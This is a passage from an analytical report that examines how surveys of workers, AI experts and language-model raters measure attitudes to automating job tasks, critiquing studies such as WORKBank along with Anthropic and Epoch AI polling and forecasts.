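Where the answer bands begin and end also affects how the results can be read. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports that about 33% of respondents chose the band from 30% to 60% for today, 14% chose 60% to 90%, and 4% chose the top band. These add up to the "half of Claude users" in the headline, but some of them may think AI can do only a third of their work, because the lowest of these bands begins at 30%. Only 18% chose a band entirely above 50%. A second questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, asks what percentage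 of their work people could "fully delegate" to Claude in 12 months, in five equal bands. Someone with 35% in mind would choose the band from 20% to 40% there, which has a midpoint of 30%, but in the Economic Index Survey would choose a band with a midpoint of 45%, the number Anthropic uses in its calculations.

For *Many Americans in the labor force say AI could do some* (2025), the polling company Verasight asked people how much of what they do in their job "can be done with AI." The word "with" makes the question cover both augmentation and automation. An accountant's entire job can be done with a spreadsheet, for example, even though the spreadsheet can't do the job itself. Yet Verasight summarizes the answers as the amount of work that AI "could do" or "could handle," so, like Shao and colleagues, it describes the answers in terms that the respondents never saw.

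The research organization Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed US adults in July about their current use of AI for Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). For each of ten tasks based on O*NET, workers reported whether they use AI, how much of the task it performs, whether they save time and how heavily they edit the output. Workers can answer these questions mostly from memory, which makes them easier to answer accurately. But the answers don't show what workers would like or what AI could do if employers allowed it.

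Epoch AI also asked whether AI now does all or nearly all of any task that the worker or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. One in five respondents said yes. They were reporting on the automation of someone else's work. They may regard AI as a help, but their answers don't include the view of the contractor, who may no longer be getting the work.

In an earlier poll for Epoch AI, Ipsos (2026) asked employed AI users in March whether AI now does parts of their job that they used to do themselves, and 20% said yes. Asked separately, 15% said they had started doing new tasks at work that they wouldn't have done without AI. The first question comes close to measuring automation, but "parts of your job" could be as small as the data gathering in a credit assessment. The second measures a kind of augmentation that WORKBank misses, because its workers can only rate tasks that O*NET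 already lists.

Suppose that an accountant would love to hand over most of her reports, uses AI for drafts, and finds that the drafts always need her corrections. Her answers might look like this:

| Survey | What she answers about | Her likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| WORKBank, desire (Shao and colleagues) | How much she wants AI to do a report, if it could do all of it | "A lot" |
| WORKBank, agency (Shao and colleagues) | How much collaboration the report would need | "Considerable" |
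| Economic Index Survey (Anthropic) | Share of her tasks AI could do entirely on its own | "Almost none" |
| Verasight | How much of her job "can be done with AI" | "Most" |
| July 2026 survey (Epoch AI) | How much of a task AI performs now | Part of it |

A journalist with only one of these rows could describe her as eager for automation, safe from it or already exposed to it.

Surveys also define AI differently. The October poll covered in Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) defined an "AI service" at the start as a consumer product such as ChatGPT or Claude. The survey behind the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples of AI. A doctor who dictates notes to ordinary speech recognition software uses AI under the second description but not the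 first. Epoch AI warns that even smaller changes between its own polls, such as "past 7 days" in place of "past week," may affect the answers.

### Open interviews that researchers code afterwards

Open questions avoid some of these problems because workers choose their own words, but sorting the answers is difficult. Shao and colleagues had a language model find topics in the spoken interviews, starting from a prompt about workers' most common fears of automation. But workers had only described how they envisioned using AI, and 28% expressed a fear, concern or negative feeling.

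Percentages from this kind of analysis are easy to misread. Shao and colleagues found that 23% of the workers with concerns feared replacement, which is about 6% of everyone interviewed. The project's website gives the 23% without mentioning that it covers only workers with concerns. Many of the other 94% may have been worried about job loss but not thought of it when answering a question about daily use. A closed question, such as WORKBank's rating of worry for each task, by contrast, raises the subject with people who might never have thought of it.

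Anthropic's survey ends by asking respondents to "dream big" and describe the economy they hope AI will have shaped in ten years. A classifier then assigns themes to the answers. Over half of respondents mentioned meaningful work in collaboration with AI or new kinds of job, and just over half mentioned the automation of tedious work. Respondents can mention both, which is an advantage over scales that force a choice. But the question asks only about hopes, so the answers can't show how many people expect those hopes to go unmet.

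Ranjit and colleagues had workers rate how meaningful their tasks are on 33 items, then answer 12 items about the traits an AI system should have, instead of asking them directly whether they want automation. This captures more of what workers value but makes the questionnaire much longer.

### Do wording and framing change the answers?

The best test of WORKBank's prompts would be to omit the questions about worry and enjoyment for a random half of the workers, but WORKBank has no such comparison group. Shao and colleagues stress that workers want many tasks automated even after considering job loss and enjoyment, which implies that the prompts make people more cautious. The question about job loss probably does. The question about enjoyment could have either effect, since workers who have just said they hate a task may ask for AI to take it over to be consistent. Ghia and colleagues presented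 the tasks in random order, which stops one task from regularly influencing another but doesn't test the effect of question order within a task.

Experiments on related questions suggest that style affects answers less than content does. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analyzed the answers 815 people in the US gave to questions about AI before and after reading several pages about it. Some read descriptions with human-like language, such as that models "think," and others read versions without it. The human-like language had little or no effect on most answers, including those about AI replacing human work.

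Another group of 97 read articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society less favorably and had less confidence in safety testing, but their answers about replacing human work hardly changed. Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For the combined measure of work replacement, the data were about seven times as likely under the hypothesis of no change as under the alternative they tested.

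This is only mildly reassuring for surveys like WORKBank, because none of the questions concerned the respondent's own tasks. They were about whether AI will match doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years, whether people would prefer it to them, and whether it will replace experts and human interaction. The articles were also about catastrophe in general, and facts about employment might have more effect on opinions about employment.

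What people are told about automation, and how it is framed, seem to affect their views and plans. In a survey experiment in the US and Germany, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, gave randomly chosen respondents scientific information about how automation is likely to affect the labor market. The information reduced their concerns, although the effect depended on their prior beliefs. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) cites two similar results. Jeffrey (2021) found that the framing of automation influences people's policy preferences, and Lergetporer and colleagues (2023) found that workers change their training plans after learning how automatable their occupation is.

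A survey that opens with a paragraph about AI and jobs could get different answers from one that doesn't. If everyone reads the same paragraph, it distorts comparisons between sectors only if it affects workers in some sectors more than others. That could happen, for example, if workers in one occupational group already knew the facts in it and those in another did not.

Offering "help" as an option may affect answers more than any introduction does. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs*, a SUFE Academic Newsletter summary of research by Riley and a coauthor, reports 94% support for using current AI to augment people and much less support for replacing them. When nearly everyone agrees, the question can't reveal much about how sectors differ.

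### Do people expect AI to affect others more than themselves?

Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg found that a majority of survey respondents considered digital technologies and automation a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects.

The two answers needn't conflict. If automation eliminated one job in ten, it would be a major threat to employment, but nine in ten workers would still be right to feel safe. A fairer test is to ask about the same event for different people. Anthropic's survey asks how likely the respondent, a peer, a junior colleague and a senior colleague each are to lose their job in the next year. About 10% of respondents thought they were likely or very likely to lose their own job. Respondents worried more about other people, and most about junior colleagues. Over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing their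 job above 60%.

Some of that gap may also reflect a real difference in risk. Anthropic's respondents are disproportionately managers and computing professionals in stable jobs, and their junior colleagues may be at greater risk. Lergetporer and colleagues provide stronger evidence of a bias. They found that workers underestimate how automatable their occupations are, although the study's benchmark was itself an estimate, made before the current generation of AI systems.

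How worried workers appear depends partly on the form of answer a survey asks for. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, asked US workers for the probability that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years, and the average answer was 20%. This figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 10%, which is the share of people who call job loss likely within one year, from any cause. If a tenth of workers put their risk at 80% and the rest put theirs at 13%, the average would be about 20%, but only a tenth would call job loss likely.

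Workers in WORKBank rate only tasks from their own occupation, so any tendency to see their own work as special would raise the agency ratings in every sector. The ranking of sectors would stay the same if this tendency were equally strong in all of them, but that seems unlikely, because attitudes to automation also depend on things other than the task. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that workers who are satisfied with their jobs and feel valued by their employer are more optimistic about automation. A sector with better employers could therefore appear more open to AI even if its tasks were no different.

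### Why workers might answer guardedly

Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may withhold honest answers because they worry about job security or surveillance. An accountant who says AI should do her main task "entirely," with "no collaboration needed," has given a reason to eliminate her position. If she fears that her employer might see her answers, or that companies will use the data to decide what to automate, it is safer to report a low desire for automation and a high level of collaboration. Such caution would bias both of WORKBank's scales toward keeping people involved.

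Direct evidence for this is lacking, but there is good evidence that people conceal how they *use* AI. In a survey for *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 112 of 180 language model users (62%) said they had used one in secret, though not necessarily at work.

Workers can have good reason to hide how much they use AI, because evaluators may penalize them for it. In an experiment described in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied on AI less when others could see how much they used it, and they performed worse as a result. Workers were later rehired as evaluators and shown both accuracy and reliance on AI. On average, they penalized a worker slightly more for adopting three additional AI recommendations than for one wrong answer.

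Surveys can reduce this problem by asking about rules and behavior separately. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) first asked freelancers how they interpreted a client's policy on AI, with answers ranging from no use at all to "I can use AI to automate my work." It then offered the same choices for what they would do "in reality." Where the two answers differ, a survey that asked only one of the questions would mislead. WORKBank could also have paired its questions, for example by asking workers what they want for themselves and what they would tell their manager.

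Workers probably felt less pressure to be guarded in WORKBank than they would in a survey run by an employer, because their answers went to university researchers, who kept personal information separate from the task ratings. But workers also had to describe their work aloud and then give their income and zip code, which may not have felt very anonymous. Respondents to Anthropic's survey may even have felt the opposite pressure, since people answering questions from the maker of a product they use every week have less reason to play down what it can do.

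Workers' fear of replacement probably differs by sector, which would distort comparisons between sectors more than if workers everywhere were equally guarded. Workers in an occupational group that has already seen layoffs have more reason to insist that their tasks need them, and in the averages, their caution would look the same as a difference in the work itself.

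## How do experts and language models rate the same tasks?

AI experts have less reason than workers to answer guardedly, because they are not rating their own jobs. They also know more about what AI can do. But there are few of them, and most know the work only from a one-sentence description. To get more ratings, some researchers have a language model imitate the people they could not survey.

### From labeled occupations to rated tasks

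For Frey and Osborne's 2013 forecast, machine learning researchers hand-labeled only a small set of occupations as automatable or not, and a statistical model used those labels to score the rest. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes a survey in which both experts and non-experts did the same kind of labeling. The survey also asked both groups when machines would reach a high level of intelligence, to see whether people who were cautious about one question were cautious about the other.

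Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019) shifted the focus from occupations to tasks, asking over 150 experts in machine learning, robotics and AI how automatable specific tasks were at the time. They collected more than 4,500 ratings, then used a model to link them to the skills, knowledge and abilities each task requires and to estimate scores for over 2,000 work activities. Eloundou and colleagues later asked raters to apply a fixed threshold, whether the time a task takes would fall by at least half, instead of giving a general impression.

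These scores are outdated because they describe older technology, but the method of collecting a few human judgments and having a model extend them is still in use. Evidence that such predictions come true is limited. Epoch AI's *Challenges in Predicting AI Automation* concludes that economy-wide changes in hiring and wages have partly validated several methods of predicting automation by software and robots. For AI, it finds only early evidence, from hiring at individual firms.

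### Who rated the tasks in WORKBank?

Shao and colleagues recruited their 52 experts by word of mouth. Twenty-five were PhD students, six were postdoctoral researchers, six were professors, and 15 worked in industry, at companies such as Google and Amazon. Fourteen of the students and postdocs were at Stanford, and eight of the industry experts had less than three years' experience.

The experts used the same five-point scales as the workers but judged what AI systems could do at the time. They rated how far AI could automate each task and what level of human involvement was feasible. At least two experts rated each task, an average of 32 or more tasks per expert. The only requirement for experts was knowledge of AI, although the tasks ranged from tracing lost baggage to keeping records of oil drilling.

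An expert who reads the description of the credit analyst's task may imagine complete, legible accounts. The analyst may know that half the accounts arrive as poor scans and that some owners leave out their debts. The expert would then misjudge the task, even while being right about what AI can do with good data.

### How well did the experts agree?

Shao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how much raters disagree about the same task with how much they would disagree by chance:

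alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.539 for AI's capability and 0.511 for the feasible level of human involvement. Experts rating the same task therefore disagreed 46% as much as chance would produce on capability, and 49% as much on human involvement.

As a made-up example, suppose disagreement is measured by the squared difference between two ratings, and that this averages 2 for ratings picked at random from the whole dataset. With an alpha of 0.539, it would average 0.92 for two ratings of the same task, which typically means they are about one step apart on the five-point scale. One step can be the difference between H2 (automation) and H3 (augmentation).

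Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised researchers to rely on values of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. Both WORKBank values are below 0.667. Averaging two experts' ratings improves reliability because their errors partly cancel out. By the standard Spearman–Brown formula, the average would have a reliability of about 0.70 for capability and 0.68 for human involvement, just high enough for tentative conclusions.

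The experts' initial agreement may have been lower. Shao and colleagues arranged additional reviews to keep the standard deviation of each task's ratings at 1 or below, so they would have sought further review of a task that one expert rated 1 and another rated 4. They don't specify whether they calculated alpha before or after these reviews. If they did so afterward, the values overstate how often two experts working independently would agree.

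The ratings may be inaccurate even where they agree. More than a quarter of the experts came from one university, and people who build AI agents for a living may be similarly optimistic about them.

### Where workers and experts disagree

Shao and colleagues gave each task two levels on the Human Agency Scale, one by majority vote of the workers and one by majority vote of the experts. The two levels match on 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than experts on 47.5% of tasks and a lower one on about 26%. According to the project's website, the workers' level is two steps above the experts' on 16.4% of tasks. Shao and colleagues don't report how often the experts' level is two steps above the workers'.

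The 26.9% match rate is low, since workers and experts would have matched on 20% of tasks if both had picked among the five levels at random. In many occupations both groups favored the middle of the scale, which makes chance matches even more common. Workers and experts may therefore agree very little about which tasks need people. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, because when two experts choose different levels, the recorded level depends on the tie-breaking rule.

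The experts rated 16 of the 104 occupations mostly at H1, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents. Those 16 include five of the ten occupations where workers' and experts' ratings differ most. This is partly because H1 is the lowest level on the scale, so workers who disagree with an H1 rating can only choose a higher one. At the other end of the scale, editors were the only occupation whose workers mostly chose H5. The experts, judging by the AI of early 2025, mostly chose H5 for mathematicians and aerospace engineers.

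Shao and colleagues think the gap may be a sign of future friction, as AI becomes able to do work that people want to keep. That is plausible, but ratings alone can't establish it. Workers may know about parts of a task that its description omits, underestimate AI, or be protecting their jobs. The wording of the question probably also pushes their answers upward. The analyst's employer should listen to her before buying the system if she is right about the poor scans, but a demonstration might change her mind if she has never seen a good system. Researchers could learn more by showing both groups what a real system produces for the same task and asking them again.

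### The four zones

Shao and colleagues sorted the tasks into four zones by how much workers wanted each task automated and how capable experts rated AI at doing it. The last column below, calculated from their totals, gives the share of tasks each zone would have if the two ratings were unrelated.

| Zone | Workers' desire | AI's capability | Share of tasks | Share if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
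| Automation "Green Light" | High | High | 43.1% | 41.7% |
| Automation "Red Light" | Low | High | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| R&D Opportunity | High | Low | 12.7% | 14.1% |
| Low Priority | Low | Low | 12.6% | 11.2% |

The last two columns are nearly the same, which fits the weak correlation of 0.17 that Shao and colleagues found between desire and capability. The Green Light zone is the largest mainly because experts rated capability as high for about three-quarters of all tasks, so its size isn't evidence that AI is especially good at the tasks workers want to hand over.

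The zones also depend on the cutoff for "high" desire. The two high-desire zones contain 55.8% of the tasks, but only 46.1% of tasks average above 3, which is how Shao and colleagues define a positive attitude elsewhere. The zones must therefore use a more inclusive cutoff, but they are described only as "high" and "low." Tasks that average exactly 3 may count as high. There would have to be about 82 of them, which is plausible when each average comes from a handful of workers. Or the cutoff may be the average for the whole dataset, if that is slightly below 3.

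Under the stricter definition, the Green Light zone shrinks to about 36% and the Red Light zone grows to about 39%, assuming the tasks that drop out of the high-desire zones are as often within AI's capability as those that stay. The same data would then suggest that workers don't want AI to do most of what it can do.

Shao and colleagues checked the zones on 238 tasks for which workers' ratings agreed relatively well and were far from the overall average. Each zone's share of tasks changed by less than three percentage points, so the overall mix seems fairly stable. However, this doesn't test whether a particular task would stay in its zone if other people rated it.

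Shao and colleagues used a language model to match AI companies backed by the startup investor Y Combinator to the tasks, and 41.0% of the matches fell in the Red Light and Low Priority zones. They call this a critical mismatch, but those two zones contain 44.2% of all tasks, so investment spread evenly across tasks would have put a slightly larger share there. The result suggests indifference to what workers want more than a preference for unwanted automation. *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), reports the figure as 41% of tasks rather than 41% of matches between companies and tasks.

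### Ratings from a language model

Ranjit and colleagues had 202 workers and 197 AI developers rate 171 tasks in 12 occupational groups. The researchers then told the language model GPT-4o to answer as a worker or a developer in a given occupation, and it rated 10,131 tasks in 19 groups. People had rated fewer than 2% of these tasks, and none in seven of the groups.

To check the simulated ratings, Ranjit and colleagues treated GPT-4o as an additional rater of the 171 tasks and measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between tasks rather than from the raters or noise. Adding GPT-4o's ratings raised agreement, but so did adding the same ratings shuffled so that they no longer matched the right tasks, though by less.

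| Raters | Agreement among people alone | Gain from adding GPT-4o | Gain from adding its shuffled ratings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 0.634 | 0.108 | 0.079 | 0.029 |
| Developers | 0.629 | 0.044 | 0.016 | 0.028 |

Ranjit and colleagues attribute the gain from shuffled ratings to a stabilizing effect on the variance. They conclude that GPT-4o's judgments match people's in substance, because the real ratings did significantly better than the shuffled ones, but the difference was small. For workers, nearly three-quarters of the improvement remained after shuffling removed any link between the model's ratings and the tasks.

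Another check, which compares GPT-4o's ratings with workers' ratings, is less demanding than it appears. GPT-4o differed from a worker by 1.10 points on average, only slightly more than the average difference of about 1.02 between two workers. Typical answers are close to most people's answers, so if workers' ratings vary little from task to task, a model could do just as well by giving the usual answer to each question without reading the task.

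GPT-4o's ratings were rarely far from the human ones. One exception was the task "review, classify, and record survey data in preparation for computer analysis." GPT-4o treated it as routine, while a person who rated it emphasized creativity and moral judgment. Ranjit and colleagues consider both views reasonable. Still, a survey of workers is meant to pick up aspects of a task that an outsider would not guess from its description.

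Ranjit and colleagues also repeated their main analyses with human ratings alone. People and GPT-4o agreed on the relationship between meaningful work and AI exposure for six of the seven dimensions that had stood out. The exception was whether a task requires novel ideas or creativity, which is central to the paper's main finding. These checks all use the same 171 tasks, so they can't show how well GPT-4o rates tasks in the seven groups without human ratings.

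A score for one of those groups is GPT-4o's guess at what workers in that group would say. If the guess relies on a stereotype of the occupation, rating thousands more tasks will repeat the stereotype and make the average look more precise. GPT-4o had already misjudged some occupations when Ranjit and colleagues used it to select computer-based work for this study. It left out nurses and teachers, and the researchers had to exempt 427 occupations from its filter by hand.

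A more relevant test would compare GPT-4o's average rating for each of the 12 surveyed groups with the workers' average for that group. If the model ranked those groups correctly, its ranking of the others would deserve some trust. Until then, sector results based only on simulated ratings are hypotheses that still need to be tested with a survey.

The problem may soon affect more than a few academic papers, because O*NET has adopted a similar approach for its data on work styles, the personal qualities that occupations call for. *Using a Hybrid Artificial Intelligence-Expert Method to Develop Work Style Ratings* (Putka, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how O*NET combines AI with expert judgment.

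### Experts' answers depend on the question

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

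In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, researchers put the automation of all occupations more than 60 years later than the automation of all tasks. The two dates should be close together, because an occupation consists largely of tasks and both questions told respondents to consider what would be feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it. In the 2016 round, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes, researchers put the automation of all occupations 122 years away.

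Grace and colleagues don't know the reason. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about actual jobs may have made them more cautious. They may also have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or assumed that employers would have to adopt the technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, also treats the occupations question as one about economic deployment, although the question's wording rules that out.

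Forecasts also depend on the form of the answer. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents to give probabilities for fixed years and the other half to give years for fixed probabilities. On the question about all tasks, the first group put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second group put it 17 years away.

Other surveys use different definitions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a 2019 survey that asked when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Its dates therefore aren't directly comparable with those of Grace and colleagues.

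Researchers can also misreport the answers to their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The institute's report at first gave this as the probability of the scenario itself, and the institute corrected it after criticism, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

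WORKBank's experts rated only tasks. If they resemble the researchers in these surveys, they would have been much more cautious about whole occupations. They might therefore reject the average of their own task ratings for legal or computing work as an estimate for lawyers or programmers.

The jobs that AI researchers named in 2023 as among the last to be automated also seem to conflict with WORKBank. They most often named jobs in the computer and mathematical group (91 answers), ahead of science (77) and health care practitioners (56), while WORKBank's experts put computer programmers mostly at H1. But the same group includes mathematicians, whom those experts put at H5, and AI researchers, who may find it hard to imagine their own work being automated. The two sets of answers could therefore be consistent, and neither would support a single claim about all computing jobs.

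AI Impacts, which runs the survey, conducted another round in 2024. Its October 2025 *FAQ* listed the results as "coming soon," and they do not appear to have been published since. The 2023 answers are therefore the latest available, although they are three years old. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds alone, the forecast date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier.

### How quickly do capability ratings age?

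WORKBank's experts judged the AI systems of early 2025. The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of how much those systems have changed since. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

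Experts had rated capability as high for three-quarters of WORKBank's tasks only months before the best agent failed on 39 of 40 freelance projects. The two results don't contradict each other, because a freelance project is usually bigger than an O*NET task, but a "high" rating evidently did not mean that a client would have accepted the work.

Shao and colleagues wanted later rounds to track changes in what AI can do, but the project had announced no new expert ratings as of May 2026. The closest substitute is *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a performance test built on WORKBank. Its annotators turned work that WORKBank's workers wanted to hand over to AI into 130 test tasks in 35 occupations. For example, an agent might have to reconcile several years of water-quality data with official guidance so that a reporter can use the data. The agent earns credit for a line of reasoning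 only if every step is correct.

The best of 36 combinations of model and software, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, scored 45.9% on the harder half of the tasks. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 just as WORKBank's data collection ended, scored 21.9% with the same software. The overall score thus more than doubled in about a year. It rose in every occupational group, but not equally:

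| Occupational group | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Arts and media | 35.6% | 64.2% |
| Office and administrative support | 16.0% | 47.8% |
| Architecture and engineering | 14.7% | 46.6% |
| Business and finance | 27.8% | 46.1% |
| Computer and mathematical | 21.4% | 39.2% |
| Management | 15.2% | 38.8% |

Architecture and engineering went from the lowest score in this table to the third highest, overtaking computing and business. The harder half has only 65 tasks, so a few unusual ones could account for much of that change. The test also excludes work that people wanted to keep, so the high score for arts and media doesn't cover the creative tasks that many artists want to do themselves. Still, if AI improves faster in some kinds of work than in others, old expert ratings can be too low overall and also put the sectors in the wrong order.

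As AI improves, tasks move from R&D Opportunity to Green Light, and from Low Priority to Red Light. Monitoring budgets and creating production schedules, which Stanford HAI gave as examples of tasks that workers wanted automated but AI could not yet do, are likely candidates to become Green Light. If AI became capable of every task in WORKBank while workers' wishes stayed the same, about 56% of tasks would be Green Light and 44% Red Light. The experts' ratings would no longer distinguish between tasks, so a task's zone would depend only on what workers want and where Shao and colleagues set the cutoff.

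## Which tasks do workers want automated, and why?

Across all sectors, workers surveyed for WORKBank leaned toward automation for slightly under half of their tasks. They most wanted to hand over record-keeping and scheduling, and least wanted to hand over design, editing and some kinds of contact with customers and suppliers. Enjoyment of a task, fear of job loss and a sense that the task is pointless all seem to affect these preferences, but none of them explains much of the variation on its own.

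### The top and bottom of the list

As mentioned earlier, the average desire for automation was above 3 ("Moderately") for 46.1% of the tasks. Strong averages in either direction were rare, with about 87% of tasks between 2 and 4. These examples come from Shao and colleagues' lists of the 20 most wanted and 20 least wanted automations:

| Occupation | Task | Average desire |
|---|---|---|
| Tax preparers | Schedule appointments with clients | 5.00 |
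| Public safety telecommunicators | Maintain files relating to emergency calls | 4.67 |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | Issue and record corrections to pay | 4.60 |
| Statisticians | Report results, including in graphs and tables | 4.50 |
| Logistics analysts | Use analytic methods to predict or control operations | 4.33 |
| Graphic designers | Create designs and sample layouts | 1.78 |
| Accountants and auditors | Prepare or analyze financial records to check their accuracy | 1.75 |
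| Librarians | Classify and catalog books and other materials | 1.67 |
| Editors | Write stories, articles or newsletters | 1.60 |
| Logistics analysts | Contact vendors about the availability of materials | 1.50 |
| Travel clerks | Trace customers' lost or delayed baggage | 1.50 |

Roughly half of the top 20 tasks involve keeping records or storing and backing up files. Editors and graphic designers account for eight of the bottom 20.

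Shao and colleagues conclude that workers want AI to take over repetitive and low-value tasks. Their lists of the tasks workers most and least want automated mostly fit this conclusion, but both contain exceptions. Librarians want to keep cataloging books, while logistics analysts would gladly give up applying analytic methods to logistics, even though cataloging sounds more routine. Graphic designers gave a rating of only 1.67 to automating the work of keying information into a computer to create layouts. Travel clerks don't want AI to trace lost baggage, perhaps because the task, though it must often be tedious, also involves a worried customer.

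The exact ranks deserve little weight because each task had few ratings, about eight on average at most. Some evidently had fewer, since averages such as 4.67 and 1.67 are what three raters would produce. The 5.00 for scheduling appointments means that every tax preparer who rated the task chose "Entirely," which is much more likely with a few raters than with thirty. Chance is also most likely to have exaggerated the extreme averages. If Shao and colleagues repeated the survey, many of these tasks would probably move toward the middle, although record-keeping would probably still rank above graphic design.

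### The reasons workers chose

Workers who rated their desire for automation at 3 or higher could select any number of six reasons. The most common, selected in 69.4% of these responses, was that automation would free up time for higher-value work. Workers selected repetitiveness or tedium in 46.6% of responses, better quality of work also in 46.6%, and stress in 25.5%.

The most common reason, freeing time for more valuable work, doesn't show that the task itself has low value, because almost any task takes time that a worker could spend on something more valuable. Workers who simply wanted to go home earlier would probably have chosen it too, since none of the six options mentions working less.

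Workers cited repetitiveness in 46.6% of favorable responses, so more than half didn't include that reason. The figure also lacks a comparison, because workers who rated their desire at 1 or 2 didn't see the list. If workers would have called the same share of the tasks they wanted to keep "repetitive", then repetitiveness wouldn't explain which tasks they wanted to hand over. The examples at the top of the list make that unlikely, but the percentages don't rule it out.

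Shao and colleagues infer from these reasons that AI agents could take over burdensome tasks without replacing people, and Erik Brynjolfsson draws a similar conclusion in Stanford University's *What workers really want from AI*. The answers show that many workers hope for this. But a payroll clerk will get better work after AI takes over the corrections only if her employer has such work for her, and the survey didn't ask employers.

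### Enjoyment and fear of job loss

Two of WORKBank's other questions allow a better comparison because workers answered them for every task they rated. Workers tend to want less automation of tasks they enjoy and of tasks whose automation would make them worry about losing their jobs. Across tasks, desire for automation has a Spearman correlation of −0.28 with enjoyment and −0.22 with worry about job loss. Spearman correlations compare rankings and run from −1 to 1.

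The links are real but weak, and workers would hand over many of the tasks they enjoy. Squaring the correlations shows that about 8% of the variation in how tasks rank for automation desire goes with enjoyment, and about 5% with fear of job loss. With a correlation of −0.28, about 59% of the more enjoyed half of tasks would fall in the lower half for automation desire, compared with 50% if enjoyment and desire were unrelated. The equivalent figure for fear of job loss is about 57%. Both estimates assume that the ratings follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

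Averages from a few raters are noisy, which weakens correlations, so the true correlations may be stronger than the measured ones. But the order of the questions may have led some workers to adjust their answers to be consistent, which would have strengthened the measured correlations. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

Fear and dislike of automation can also have a common cause. An editor may want to keep writing articles because writing is what she is good at, and for the same reason she may expect to lose her job if AI writes them. Reassuring her that her job is safe wouldn't necessarily make her want to give up the writing.

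### What workers objected to

In the spoken interviews, workers explained in their own words why they resist AI. Among those who voiced concerns, 45.0% doubted AI's accuracy, capability or reliability, and 23.0% feared being replaced. Another 16.3% mentioned its lack of human qualities or abilities, and 15.6% thought it didn't apply to their work or wasn't useful for it. Stanford University's article and the project's website don't mention that these percentages leave out workers without concerns. The article also describes the concern about human qualities as a lack of human oversight, which is a different worry.

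About 61% of the concerns are doubts about whether AI works or is useful. These doubts date from the first half of 2025 and could fade as AI improves. One mathematician, for example, thought AI was useless "at this moment." Other objections have less to do with performance. An art director was willing to use AI to make sorting through photographs less tedious but ruled out using it to create content.

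People can also hold both kinds of objection. Another art director, who commissions work from anime artists, would never use AI to replace them. The director also wouldn't use AI to brainstorm, but because it did the job badly. A better system might change the director's mind about brainstorming but not about replacing artists. A low rating of automation desire could reflect either objection, so nobody can tell from the ratings alone how much of the resistance will last.

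### How much involvement workers expect to keep

H3 (equal partnership) was the most common level in 47 of the 104 occupations in WORKBank, or 45.2%. Stanford University's article instead reports this as 45.2% of *respondents* wanting an equal partnership. It also gives 35.6% as the share of respondents who favor human oversight at critical points. That percentage corresponds to 37 of the 104 occupations, so it is probably the share in which H4 was most common. If so, the most common level counts as augmentation in 85 of the 104 occupations, including editors, for whom it was H5.

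H3 can be the most common level in an occupation without covering most of its tasks. WORKBank has about eight tasks per occupation, so three at H3 could be enough. This is another reason to treat the 47 occupations as only modest evidence that workers want an equal partnership. The evidence that workers expect to stay involved in some way is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the difference between H3 and H4.

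This result is compatible with a fairly high desire for automation, because the two questions are about different AI systems. A statistician could want a perfect system to write her reports and still expect to check the reports that a real system writes.

In the interviews, workers most often wanted an AI system with a particular role (23.1%). For example, one person who works with genetic data wanted an agent to check the quality reports on new sequencing data and point out problems. Almost as many workers (23.0%) wanted a general assistant, 16.5% mentioned automating part of their work outright, and 12.0% described dividing tasks between themselves and AI. One worker who wanted a research assistant said they review every answer because AI isn't accurate enough.

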